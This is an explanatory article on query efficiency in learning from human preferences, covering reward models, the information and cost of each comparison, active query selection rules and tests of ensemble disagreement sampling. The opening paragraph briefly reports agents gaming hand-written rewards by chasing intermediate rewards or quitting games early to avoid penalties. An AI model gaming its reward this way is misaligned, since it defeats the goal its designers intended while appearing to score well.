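# Query efficiency in learning from human preferences

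## What does one human comparison teach a reward model, and what does it cost?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, a reward function written by its designer scores the results, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring actions more likely. This works well when the goal is a game score, but badly for a household robot or a chatbot, where a plausible formula tends to have loopholes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that chased intermediate rewards without finishing the task, and agents that quit a game early to avoid a penalty. RLHF replaces the formula with people's judgements, which are usually comparisons. A person looks at two clips of behaviour, or two answers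 to the same question, and picks the better one.

A computer can produce behaviour around the clock, while people are slow and want to be paid. Hence the interest in query efficiency, meaning how good a system becomes for a given number of comparisons. The label budget is the number of comparisons that a training run may use. (Researchers use "comparison", "query" and "label" for the same unit.)

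### The training loop

Learning from human preferences uses two neural networks. The policy produces the behaviour and can be a robot's controller, a game player or a language model. The reward model takes in a piece of behaviour and outputs a number, which should be higher for behaviour that people like better. Training cycles through four steps.

1. The policy acts, and the computer records the result.
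2. The software takes pairs of short clips, or segments, from the recordings and shows them to a person, who says which is better.
3. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model until its numbers agree as well as possible with the answers so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its behaviour scores higher on the reward model. The changed behaviour supplies new pairs.

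Once fitted, the reward model saves human labour because it can score every moment of the agent's experience, including the great majority that no person sees. The agent can therefore keep training on unlabelled episodes.

With language models, the two "segments" are whole answers to one prompt. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators often rate the pair on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and developers then reduce the rating to a choice between A and B. Developers also prefer to collect comparisons of answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models differ in the patterns of their answers.

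### From a choice to a number

A person gives a choice and a reward model gives a number, so fitting needs a rule that connects them. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two segments, it assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's reward rises further above B's. For a video clip, r(A) is the sum of the rewards at each moment. Lambert's *Lecture 8* uses the same formula for language models, except that the reward depends on the prompt and the answer together. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the reward.

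Fitting a reward model means minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons. For one comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Suppose the model gives A a reward of 5 and B a reward of 3. The difference of 2 predicts a preference for A with probability 0.88. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.13. If the person picks B, it is 2.13. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a comparison pushes on the reward difference. Its size is 0.12 if the person picks A and 0.88 if the person picks B, so the unexpected choice pushes about seven times harder.

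### At most one bit

An answer to "which of these two is better?" is a single binary digit, and it can carry at most one bit of information about what the person wants. Usually it carries less. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the standard formula for what a comparison should teach on average:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward function)].

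H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is, given the comparisons so far. The second is the average unpredictability that would remain if the reward function were known exactly, because people make mistakes, waver and get distracted. The gain is the difference between the two terms. It comes from epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about the reward function that more comparisons would remove.

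If the true reward difference between two segments is equally likely to be +2 or −2, both answers to the comparison are equally likely, so the answer has 1 bit of entropy. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019) covers this case, in which the information gained is 1 bit minus the entropy of the noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the noise at a difference of 2 has 0.53 bits of entropy, so the comparison provides 0.47 bits of information. If earlier comparisons have already raised the probability of +2 to 95%, the same comparison provides only 0.10 bits. If the two segments are known to be equally good, the answer is unpredictable but provides no information.

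Real annotators' choices are very noisy. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites a 63% agreement rate among Anthropic's annotators on which chatbot answer was more helpful. If every annotator picked the better answer independently and with the same probability, that probability would be about 0.76, and one annotator's choice would carry at most 0.2 bits of information. This estimate is rough because some of the disagreement must reflect real differences in taste.

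Annotators can split evenly between two answers even when one is much better. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are "hard because close" from pairs that are "hard because hidden", where one answer is much better but the annotator would have to look closely to see why. A typical hidden case is a fluent answer with a subtle error. Xing's model multiplies the true reward difference by an attention factor, β, before it enters the Bradley-Terry formula. When attention is low, the information in each comparison falls with the square of β. By Xing's bound, telling a reward difference of +1 from one of −1 with a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 comparisons when β is 1, and at least 325 when β is 0.1. One cannot tell the two kinds of hard pair apart from the choices alone, and selecting queries cleverly does not help if attention stays the same.

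The evidence that annotators behave this way is weaker than the mathematics. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, 4.2% of the variation in preferences was cyclic (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise would produce on average. Limited attention could cause the difference, but Xing acknowledges that pooling many voters and many kinds of prompt could too.

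### The founding case

Two research groups independently introduced learning from preferences in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought it to modern deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. The study covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors watched two clips at a time, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and chose "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell", taking 3 to 5 seconds per pair on average. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded "can't tell" answers. Because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, they assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random. This capped the loss from a single answer at about 3, however low a probability the reward model assigned to it.

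With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward function. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the Atari agents improved substantially on most games, but results were mixed, and on Qbert the agent never got past the first level. Each result with human answers comes from a single run. A one-legged simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function was available, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

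People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' experience. In the Atari experiments, each clip covered 25 time steps, so people comparing 5,500 pairs of clips saw 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or about half a percent. The team chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, though this rule hurt performance on some tasks. They kept asking for comparisons throughout training because labels gathered only at the start gave poor results. Human answers were usually slightly less effective than simulated ones.

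In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 labels for an Atari run took roughly 5 hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Renting a machine for a day cost about $25. Because the labour and computing costs were so close, they concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further was already bringing diminishing returns. That is reasonable on their numbers, since each comparison cost less than a cent and halving the number of labels would have saved $18.

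### What a comparison costs now

That conclusion depended on the price of a label, which has risen a great deal because people now compare things that take longer to judge. Anyone can see within seconds which of two stick figures is moving to the right faster, but comparing two long answers to a difficult question requires reading both. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025), annotators needed 419 seconds per pair. At the minimum wage that Christiano's team assumed, this comes to 84 cents, more than a hundred times the 2017 figure.

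Experts cost even more, though they are not always slow. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practising lawyers compare pairs of legal documents, which took a median of 1.92 minutes. At the study's rates of $125 to $1,000 an hour, each comparison cost roughly $4 to $32. The lawyers' choices were still noisy, and each matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices only 66% of the time. Comparisons took much longer in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), where professionals spent over an hour on average comparing finished pieces of work from their own occupations. OpenAI collected these comparisons to test AI models, not to train a reward model, but they indicate how long a careful judgement takes when the work itself takes an expert about seven hours.

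Some human comparisons are still cheap. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. For language models generally, Lambert puts a single human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 over six weeks.

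Computing has also become more expensive, so the ratio of labelling costs to computing costs matters as well as the price of labelling. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs of that year's leading models. Their total comes from the revenues of labelling companies and includes every sort of human-made data, so it is weak evidence about the cost of comparisons specifically. Still, it suggests that labelling and computing costs are no longer nearly equal, as they were in 2017.

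### Three ways to measure a saving

A claim that a method "needs half the comparisons" usually means that it reached a given level of performance with half as many labels as another method. One can also fix the budget, in labels or dollars, and compare the performance each method reaches. These two measures can give very different impressions of the same data.

Banerjee and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on increasing numbers of human comparisons of summaries. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. An AI judge then compared the model's summaries with reference summaries. The model won 41% of these contests before any training. The researchers estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30, so $1,000 buys 769 of them, and after training on that many the model won only 28%. It won 31% with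 3,000 comparisons, 42% with 6,000 and 52% with 10,000. Human comparisons therefore look harmful if the budget is fixed at $1,000, but they do work if the target is a 52% win rate, which takes 10,000 of them. A saving measured at one number of comparisons may not hold at another.

Human time is a third measure, and it can give a very different result from a count of labels. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work by Riad Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time, because the earlier annotators had judged whole runs instead of short clips. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. The team looked for the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of their time working out what was happening.

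Asking for more than a choice raises the same problem. When CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators highlight the passages they liked and disliked as well as choose an answer, the time per pair rose by only 9%, to 455 seconds. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, which turned one human comparison into about ten training pairs. This didn't reduce the number of human comparisons, but it cut annotator time per training pair about ninefold. Extra detail can take much longer to collect. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), evaluators took just under a minute to make a judgement, and talking through their reasons afterwards added about five times that.

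Performance can mean either reward model fidelity (how closely the reward model matches the preferences it is meant to represent) or the quality of the policy trained on that reward model.

### Five ways to need fewer comparisons

Researchers have five main ways of stretching a label budget:

- Active query selection uses an acquisition function, a rule that scores candidate comparisons by how useful an answer should be, and sends only the best-scoring pairs to a person.
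- Ensemble disagreement sampling is a simple version of this, which trains several reward models on the same comparisons and asks about the pairs on which their predictions differ most.
- Pseudo-labelling adds training data without asking anyone, by letting the reward model in training assign preferences to unlabelled pairs.
- Unsupervised pretraining has the system learn from data without preference labels before the first comparison, so that people's answers do not have to teach it everything.
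- Language-model priors draw on what a pretrained language model already knows about human preferences, most directly by having it answer the comparisons itself, at less than a cent each by Lambert's estimate.

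## Which comparison is worth asking?

Active query selection saves comparisons because earlier answers often imply the answers to other comparisons. If a consistent person prefers A to B and B to C, there is no need to ask about A and C. Sorting shows how large the saving can be. Ten items form 45 pairs, but binary insertion sorts them with at most 25 comparisons. It adds items to a sorted list one at a time, repeatedly comparing each new item with the middle of the range where it could still belong. No method can guarantee fewer than 22 comparisons, because ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders and, in the worst case, each noiseless answer rules out at most half of those that remain.

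Fewer comparisons are enough if the preferences have structure. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, treat items as points in a space. They assume that a person has an ideal point in that space and prefers whichever item is nearer to it. Their counting formula gives only 916 possible orders for ten points in a plane, which lowers the minimum to 10 comparisons. For ten points on a line, it gives 46 orders, and the minimum is 6. For n items in d dimensions, the minimum grows like 2d log₂ n, compared with n log₂ n for items without structure.

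The algorithm adds items one at a time and asks about a pair only if the earlier answers don't already determine the result. Each comparison divides the plane along the line halfway between two items, and the answer shows which side the ideal point is on. By the k-th item, the answers have narrowed the ideal point's location to a small region, and the chance that the line for a new pair crosses this region is on the order of 1/k². The k-th item brings k − 1 new pairs, so it adds on the order of 1/k questions on average, and the total for n items grows like log n.

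Choosing pairs at random loses almost all of this saving. For ten points in a plane, Jamieson and Nowak's formula gives at most a 50% chance of knowing the order after 32 random comparisons. A 90% chance requires at least 43 of the 45 possible comparisons.

These figures assume that the positions of the items are known and that people never contradict themselves. Jamieson and Nowak also give an error-tolerant version that needs on the order of d log² n comparisons. Choosing which comparisons to ask can also help when the items' positions are unknown. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) describes a case with noisy answers in which the number of comparisons needed grows like n² with active selection and like n³ without it.

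### Five scores for a candidate question

Most of the theory assumes that the reward of a clip is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the lane. An answer about one pair of clips then shifts the predictions for many others, much as in Jamieson and Nowak's plane. The system has to learn a short list of weights, w. It keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible weights, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer:

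p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × p(w).

The Bradley-Terry model gives P(answer | w). To score a pair, the software draws perhaps a thousand sets of weights from the belief and computes, under each set, the chance that the person prefers A. In the formulas below, p̄ is the average of these chances and H is entropy.

- Predictive entropy is H(p̄). It is highest for the pair whose answer is hardest to predict.
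- Volume removal is min(p̄, 1 − p̄). Dorsa Sadigh and three colleagues brought it to robot learning in 2017. Before rescaling, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each reward function by the chance it gave to the actual answer. This shrinks the total, and the formula gives the share that disappears after the less helpful of the two answers.
- Mutual information is H(p̄) − E[H(P(A | w))], the information gain of the previous section. It also equals H(w) − E[H(w | answer)], the expected fall in the entropy of the belief. Software normally uses the first form, because the entropy of a two-way choice is much easier to compute than that of a distribution over many weights.
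- Expected value of information measures how much better the system's next decision will be. If R(b) is the reward of behaviour b, the formula is E[max_b E(R(b) | answer)] − max_b E(R(b)). A question has no value on this measure if the system would choose the same behaviour after either answer.
- Optimal experimental design looks at the features of the pairs. If x is the difference between the features of A and those of B, the design matrix V is the sum of x xᵀ over the pairs asked so far. A D-optimal design makes the determinant of V as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible weights small. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x, so a greedy algorithm takes the pair with the largest xᵀV⁻¹x, a measure of how uncertain its reward difference is. A G-optimal design minimises the largest such uncertainty over all pairs.

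### An unpredictable answer can teach nothing

Suppose that only two reward functions are left and that they are equally likely. The table scores three candidate questions.

| Chance that the person prefers A, under each reward function | Average | Predictive entropy | Volume removed | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
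| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.81 bits | 0.25 | 0.09 bits |

Suppose two reward functions are equally likely to be correct, and each predicts the probability that a person will choose A over B. If both predict 0.5, they remain equally likely whatever the person chooses. If they predict 0.9 and 0.1, choosing A raises the probability of the first reward function from 50% to 90%. If they predict 0.9 and 0.6, choosing A raises it only to 60%. Choosing B lowers it to 20%, but the person has only a 25% chance of choosing B.

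Predictive entropy and volume removal depend only on the average, so they give the useless question the same score as the best one. They also rank it above the third question, which would provide a little information. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, both measures give the highest possible score to a clip paired with an identical copy of itself. Mutual information subtracts the answer noise and gives that pair zero.

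Volume removal has a guarantee that mutual information lacks. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, build on a proof from the 2017 work. The proof shows that asking the highest-scoring question each time removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy, given about three times as many questions. But the guarantee only covers volume, and comparing a clip with itself removes half the volume even though it reveals nothing about the person's preferences. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, switched to mutual information because earlier work had found cases where volume removal failed and had consistently obtained better results with mutual information.

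Mutual information is harder to compute when the reward function is a neural network. The computation requires drawing reward functions from the belief, which is manageable with half a dozen weights. With a neural network, even a simple bell-shaped belief needs a number for every pair of weights. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid this by restricting the belief to a few directions in the space of weights. They train the network briefly on a small set of comparisons, record how its weights move, and keep the main directions of movement. They then update the belief after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements.

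On simulated control tasks, this method matched or outperformed four other Bayesian deep learning methods for a given number of comparisons and ran much faster. The policies trained on its reward models were only competitive with the others, so the clearest gain is in computing time. A more common shortcut is ensemble disagreement, which the next section covers.

### Asking ten questions at once

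Even with only a few weights, finding the best question can take longer than answering it. In experiments by Biyik and colleagues, choosing questions one at a time took 36 seconds per question for a simulated car and 146 seconds for a simulated swimmer. Sixty questions about the swimmer would keep a person waiting for almost two and a half hours. Choosing ten at a time cut the computing to about 3 seconds per question, and it also allows several people to answer in parallel. Part of the speed-up came from the batch methods picking from 500,000 pairs made in advance, while the one-at-a-time method searched all possible movements for the best pair.

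The ten pairs with the highest scores are often near-duplicates, so they make a poor batch. A small change to a clip hardly changes its features, so the neighbours of the best pair score almost as well. Each would be a good question alone, but their answers give much of the same information. In the two-function example, an answer to the question with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.53 bits. Asking it again adds only 0.21 bits, even if the person's mistakes in the two answers are independent.

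Scoring whole batches would solve this, but there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 questions from a shortlist of 200. Researchers therefore use approximations that reward variety. One of them, successive elimination, finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten are left. A more principled approach uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours varied sets. In its simplest form, the score of a batch of two questions is

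q₁² q₂² (1 − S²),

where q₁ and q₂ are their mutual information and S is their similarity, from near 0 for very different questions to 1 for identical ones. Two identical questions score zero. At a similarity of 0.9, the batch keeps only 19% of the score it would have if the questions were unrelated. For larger batches, the score is the determinant of a matrix built from the same quantities. Finding the best batch is still intractable, so the software adds one question at a time, always the one that raises the determinant most.

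Biyik and colleagues tested six batch methods on five simulated tasks: a robot arm, a car, a machine that tosses an object into a basket, a lunar lander and a swimmer. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions and had a simulated labeller answer 60 comparisons without mistakes, or 90 for the lunar lander. They then measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones. The determinantal method did best on every task except the lunar lander, where successive elimination did better. Taking the ten highest-scoring comparisons did worst overall. These tests isolate the effect of the selection rule, but they leave out answer noise and use reward functions with only a handful of features.

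The team also ran a study with ten people, who each answered 150 questions about the car and 150 about the tossing machine. The researchers judged that 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and 100 for reasonable tossing. The study had no comparison group that answered random questions, so it doesn't show how many answers were saved by selecting questions. It also used successive elimination with volume removal, not the method that did best in simulation.

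Larger batches need more answers to reach the same accuracy, because the tenth question in a batch is chosen without the answers to the other nine. With batches of ten, Bıyık and Sadigh's guarantee for volume removal weakens from three times as many questions as the best strategy to thirty times as many. That is very pessimistic, because their proof assumes that nine questions in every batch contribute nothing. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, since the first answers carry the most information. Whether it is better to wait for a better question or to ask more questions depends on how long each comparison takes the labeller. A two-minute wait for a slightly better question is too long if a person can compare two clips in three seconds, but it adds almost nothing to the total time if an expert needs an hour.

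### Learning only what changes behaviour

Mutual information treats all uncertainty about the reward function as worth removing. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, object that many different weights lead to the same behaviour. A weight for how a robot handles glass has no effect in a kitchen without glass, yet learning it reduces the entropy of the belief as much as learning a weight the robot uses all day.

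Wilde, Kulić and Smith had proposed a remedy in 2020, based on regret, the reward lost by optimising the wrong reward function. Their method looks for two reward functions, w₁ and w₂, with best behaviours b₁ and b₂, that maximise

p(w₁) p(w₂) × [R₁(b₁) − R₁(b₂) + R₂(b₂) − R₂(b₁)].

The software picks two plausible reward functions for which optimising the wrong one would give a poor result. The person then compares b₁ and b₂, the best behaviours under each. This finds good behaviour faster than choosing comparisons by mutual information, but the software has to work out the best behaviour for every reward function it considers. On a hard task, each of those could take a full training run.

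Ellis and colleagues let the designer supply a function f(w, w′) that says how well two reward functions agree in the ways that matter. It could measure whether they rank clips in the same order, for example. The best question is the one after which two reward functions drawn from the updated belief should agree most. Computed directly, this would require a new set of samples for every possible answer to every candidate question. Bayes' rule turns it into a formula that needs samples only from the current belief:

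score = Σ over answers of E[P(answer | w) P(answer | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(answer | w)].

Updating the belief for both w and w′ divides by the probability of the answer twice, and averaging over the answers multiplies by it once, so one division remains. Mutual information is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the updated probability of w.

In the two-function example, suppose first that both reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Then f is the same whichever one is true, so every question gets the same score, including the one that would yield 0.53 bits, and there is no reason to ask any of them. Now suppose that they lead to different behaviour, and let f be 0 when w and w′ are the same function and −1 when they differ. Before any question, two draws from the belief differ half the time. After the question with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, they should differ only 18% of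 the time. The question with 0.9 and 0.6 lowers the figure to 44%, and the coin toss leaves it at 50%. In this case, mutual information gives the same ranking.

The team tested the new method on tasks where people answer questions in one setting and the reward function has to work in another. In one simulation, the system learned from comparisons of a Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient, and the researchers evaluated the reward function on a different arm, a Jaco. In another, ten of 15 artificial features had a different distribution in the second setting. The new method beat mutual information on every measure of agreement they tried, by up to 85%. They got similar results when moving from one kind of text to another.

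All the answers came from a simulated labeller that picked the better option about 95% of the time. The new method also had an advantage in the tests, because it had access to the second setting and the mutual information method did not. This advantage is fair if a developer knows where the system will run. The results are weaker evidence about the ordinary case, in which people judge the same kind of behaviour that the system will later produce.

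Greedily asking the question that looks best at each step may not produce the best series of questions. If the value of further answers always diminishes in a technical sense called adaptive submodularity, the greedy approach achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement. Ellis and colleagues point out that the usual acquisition functions for reward learning do not meet this condition.

### What the recent guarantees prove

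Other theoretical work studies how many comparisons an algorithm needs to succeed with high probability. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a result for agents that must produce behaviour before asking people to compare it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that a reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any given weights.

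Searching directly for the most informative policy is computationally intractable, so their algorithm explores at random. In each round it draws random weights, with more spread in the directions where it is less certain, and trains a policy on them. A person then compares a run of this policy with a run of the previous one. To bring the final policy within ε of the best possible reward, the algorithm needs on the order of

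κ d³ / ε²

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted gap therefore quadruples the number, and doubling the number of features multiplies it by eight. The factor κ reflects how predictable the easiest comparisons are. It is 4 if all rewards are nearly equal, but about 150 if reward differences can reach 5, because answers to such lopsided questions carry little information.

A second version of the algorithm adds query selection. It collects many pairs of runs without asking anyone to compare them, then chooses which to ask about by D-optimal design. It can stop asking once the determinant reaches the value that asking about every pair once would have given. The team proves that this increases the bound on the reward lost during training by at most a constant factor, but does not prove that it needs fewer comparisons. In the worst case, no method with this kind of guarantee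 can use substantially fewer.

The evidence for a saving comes from an experiment on one of the easiest tasks in the field, balancing a pole on a simulated cart. Over ten runs, the algorithm did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward function. It used at most 150 comparisons, answered by a simulated labeller, while ordinary reinforcement learning evaluated the reward 4.9 million times. The version with optimal design performed best and used the fewest comparisons.

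Worst-case bounds like these don't distinguish an easy set of pairs from a hard one. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, prove a bound that does. Their goal is to identify the better option in every pair of a fixed set. For this goal, they argue, D-optimal and G-optimal designs look at the wrong thing. Suppose that the reward difference for one pair lies somewhere between 2 and 6, and for another between −0.5 and 0.7. The first interval is much wider, so both designs favour that pair, but its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

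half the width of the interval − |estimated reward difference|.

This gives −2 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so the rule asks about the second.

One worked example has d pairs that have nothing in common, so an answer about one gives no information about the others. The reward difference is 1 in every pair but one, where it is a small number ε. A G-optimal rule spreads its queries almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons, because it keeps querying pairs whose preferred option is already clear. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 15 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 1,500 comparisons against 115, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

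The main theorem concerns a more elaborate algorithm. The difficulty of a way of dividing up the questions is the largest ratio, over all pairs, of the variance of the estimated reward difference to the square of the true difference. The leading term in the algorithm's number of comparisons is the difficulty of the best division. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that reliably reaches the goal. Again leaving aside constants and logarithms, their leading term is within a factor of 1.2 of this bound if no reward difference exceeds 2, and within a factor of 19 if differences can reach 5.

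The constants are too large for the theorem to help decide how many labels to collect. With 15 pairs, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the proof requires about 60,000 answers on the hard pair alone. A simple majority vote on that pair would need about 1,100 answers to be right 95% of the time. The theory also assumes that one can ask people about the same pair repeatedly and get an independent answer each time. For the proof to hold, the algorithm must repeat all the questions from its main phase at the end, because the confidence bound does not cover questions chosen based on earlier answers.

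Zhao and Jun's goal is debatable because it counts all mistakes equally, even between options with nearly the same reward. At a reward difference of 0.1, people choose the better option only 52.5% of the time, and a policy that gets such a pair wrong loses very little reward. The hardest and least important pairs therefore use most of the query budget. No number of queries would settle an exact tie, so the theory has to assume there are none. Ellis and colleagues' approach could skip close pairs if f measured lost reward. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained on it.

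They tested a practical version of the elaborate algorithm on 100 artificial pairs with 15 features. The reward difference was between 0.61 and 1.00 in 60 pairs and below 0.1 in the other 40, which differed from one another in only two directions of the feature space. Over 50 runs, the algorithm settled more pairs than five other methods, both after 10,048 answers and after 20,000. Uncertainty sampling, which always queries the pair with the smallest estimated reward difference, did much worse than all the others, including random choice. It concentrated on the 40 close pairs and learned little about the directions that mattered for the easy ones. The greedy rule also did best on real comparisons of chatbot answers, where the pairs were not designed for the experiment.

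## Does asking where an ensemble disagrees save comparisons?

Mutual information requires a sample of reward functions, and a few separately trained networks can serve as that sample. Ensemble disagreement sampling uses this shortcut, and it is the most common selection rule for neural reward models because it is easy to implement. It beats random selection on some tasks, makes no difference on many others and occasionally does worse.

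### Three reward models and a shortlist

Christiano and colleagues ran the procedure like this:

1. For each of three reward models, the software draws a separate training set from the comparisons answered so far. It draws with replacement until the new set is as large as the original, so some comparisons appear several times and about 37% are missing.
2. It fits each reward model to its own training set, holding out some comparisons to check for overfitting.
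3. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour as people will see.
4. For every pair, each reward model predicts the probability that a person will prefer the first clip.
5. The tenth of the pairs with the highest variance among the three predictions goes to a person.

The policy trains on the average of the three models' rewards, after rescaling. The ensemble is therefore used both to choose pairs and to supply the reward, so a fair test of the selection rule has to change how the pairs are chosen while keeping the averaging.

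### What the variance measures

If p₁ to p_K are the predictions of K reward models and p̄ is their average, the variance is

V = [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_K − p̄)²] / K.

The variance is 0.16 for predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.02 for 0.9 and 0.6, and zero for two predictions of 0.5. Mutual information ranks these pairs in the same order, so variance shares mutual information's main advantage over predictive entropy.

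When the predictions are close together, mutual information is roughly V / (2p̄(1 − p̄)) nats, where V is the variance of the predictions, p̄ is their mean, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. The divisor is small when the answer is nearly certain, so ranking pairs by variance alone undervalues those pairs. For example, predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.010 and provide 0.03 bits, while predictions of 0.99 and 0.81 have a variance of 0.008 and provide 0.08 bits. Choosing the pair with the higher variance would therefore select the less informative one.

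A bigger problem is that three networks are a tiny sample. Suppose that two reward functions are equally likely, that one gives a probability of 0.9 that the first option is preferred and the other gives 0.1, and that each network learns one of them at random. All three networks learn the same one a quarter of the time. The variance of their predictions is then zero, even though the answer would provide an average of 0.53 bits of information about which function is right. If predictions are normally distributed, the typical error of a variance estimated from three networks is as large as the variance itself. With 42 networks, the error is about 22% of the variance.

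Christiano and colleagues called their rule "a crude approximation" and would have preferred to choose questions by their expected value of information.

### Robots and games

Christiano and colleagues tested disagreement sampling by keeping the ensemble but picking the pairs at random. They used 700 simulated labels and five runs per task for the robots, and 5,500 labels and three runs per game for Atari. Disagreement sampling made results worse on some tasks, but Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, read the results as an improvement on about three quarters of the tasks. With three to five runs per task, some of the differences in either direction are probably luck.

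Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), a group that included several of the same researchers, dropped the rule in a follow-up project. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, they trained agents on nine Atari games and chose clips uniformly at random. They explain in one sentence that ensemble uncertainty had not improved on random choice and had slowed the reward model's updates. Fitting several networks takes more computing than fitting one, so the rule is a net loss if it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

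Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) made a more careful comparison in *PEBBLE*, a method for training simulated robots that also uses three reward models. They tested random choice, ensemble disagreement and predictive entropy with 1,400 simulated labels and ten runs per task. Disagreement and entropy both beat random choice on Quadruped, a four-legged robot learning to walk, but neither did on Walker, which has two legs, or Cheetah, a running robot. On robot-arm tasks, the choice of rule made little difference to closing a drawer or opening a window, but the two uncertainty rules generally did better on harder tasks.

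Lee and colleagues conclude that selection helps on complex tasks and adds nothing on simple ones, but their test may have missed a saving in labels on the simple tasks. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE already performed as well as an agent trained on the true reward function, so a better selection rule could hardly improve the final result. A saving would be easier to see with 400 labels, a budget the team used elsewhere in the study but not to compare selection rules.

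Entropy and disagreement sampling tied on Quadruped because the simulated labeller always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Without noise in the answers, an unpredictable answer is always informative, so entropy sampling loses nothing by treating the two as the same.

Recent experiments on control tasks found similar results. Zhou and Biyik gave their simulated labeller realistic noise and compared selection rules across 12 tasks, with 60 comparisons and 12 runs per task. They tried each rule with five ways of representing uncertainty, including a five-member ensemble. Only mutual information matched or beat random choice with all five, while disagreement did worse than random with at least one. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several people with different preferences, tested entropy instead of disagreement, again choosing from ten times as many candidates as it needed.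 The gain was modest, and clip length mattered much more than which clips people compared.

### Language models

Gleave and Irving ran the first thorough test on text, using a language model with 417 million parameters and human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. To make an ensemble, they copied the pretrained model several times, gave each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer, and trained all of each copy's weights on a different random half of the comparisons. The software drew 16 comparisons at a time and revealed the human answer to the one that scored highest, repeating this until it had 4,096 answers.

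They tried three rules for choosing examples: the variance of the ensemble's predictions, the uncertainty of the average prediction, and Thompson sampling, which picks a random member and takes the example with the highest reward under that member. Over five runs, none gave significantly higher accuracy than choosing at random.

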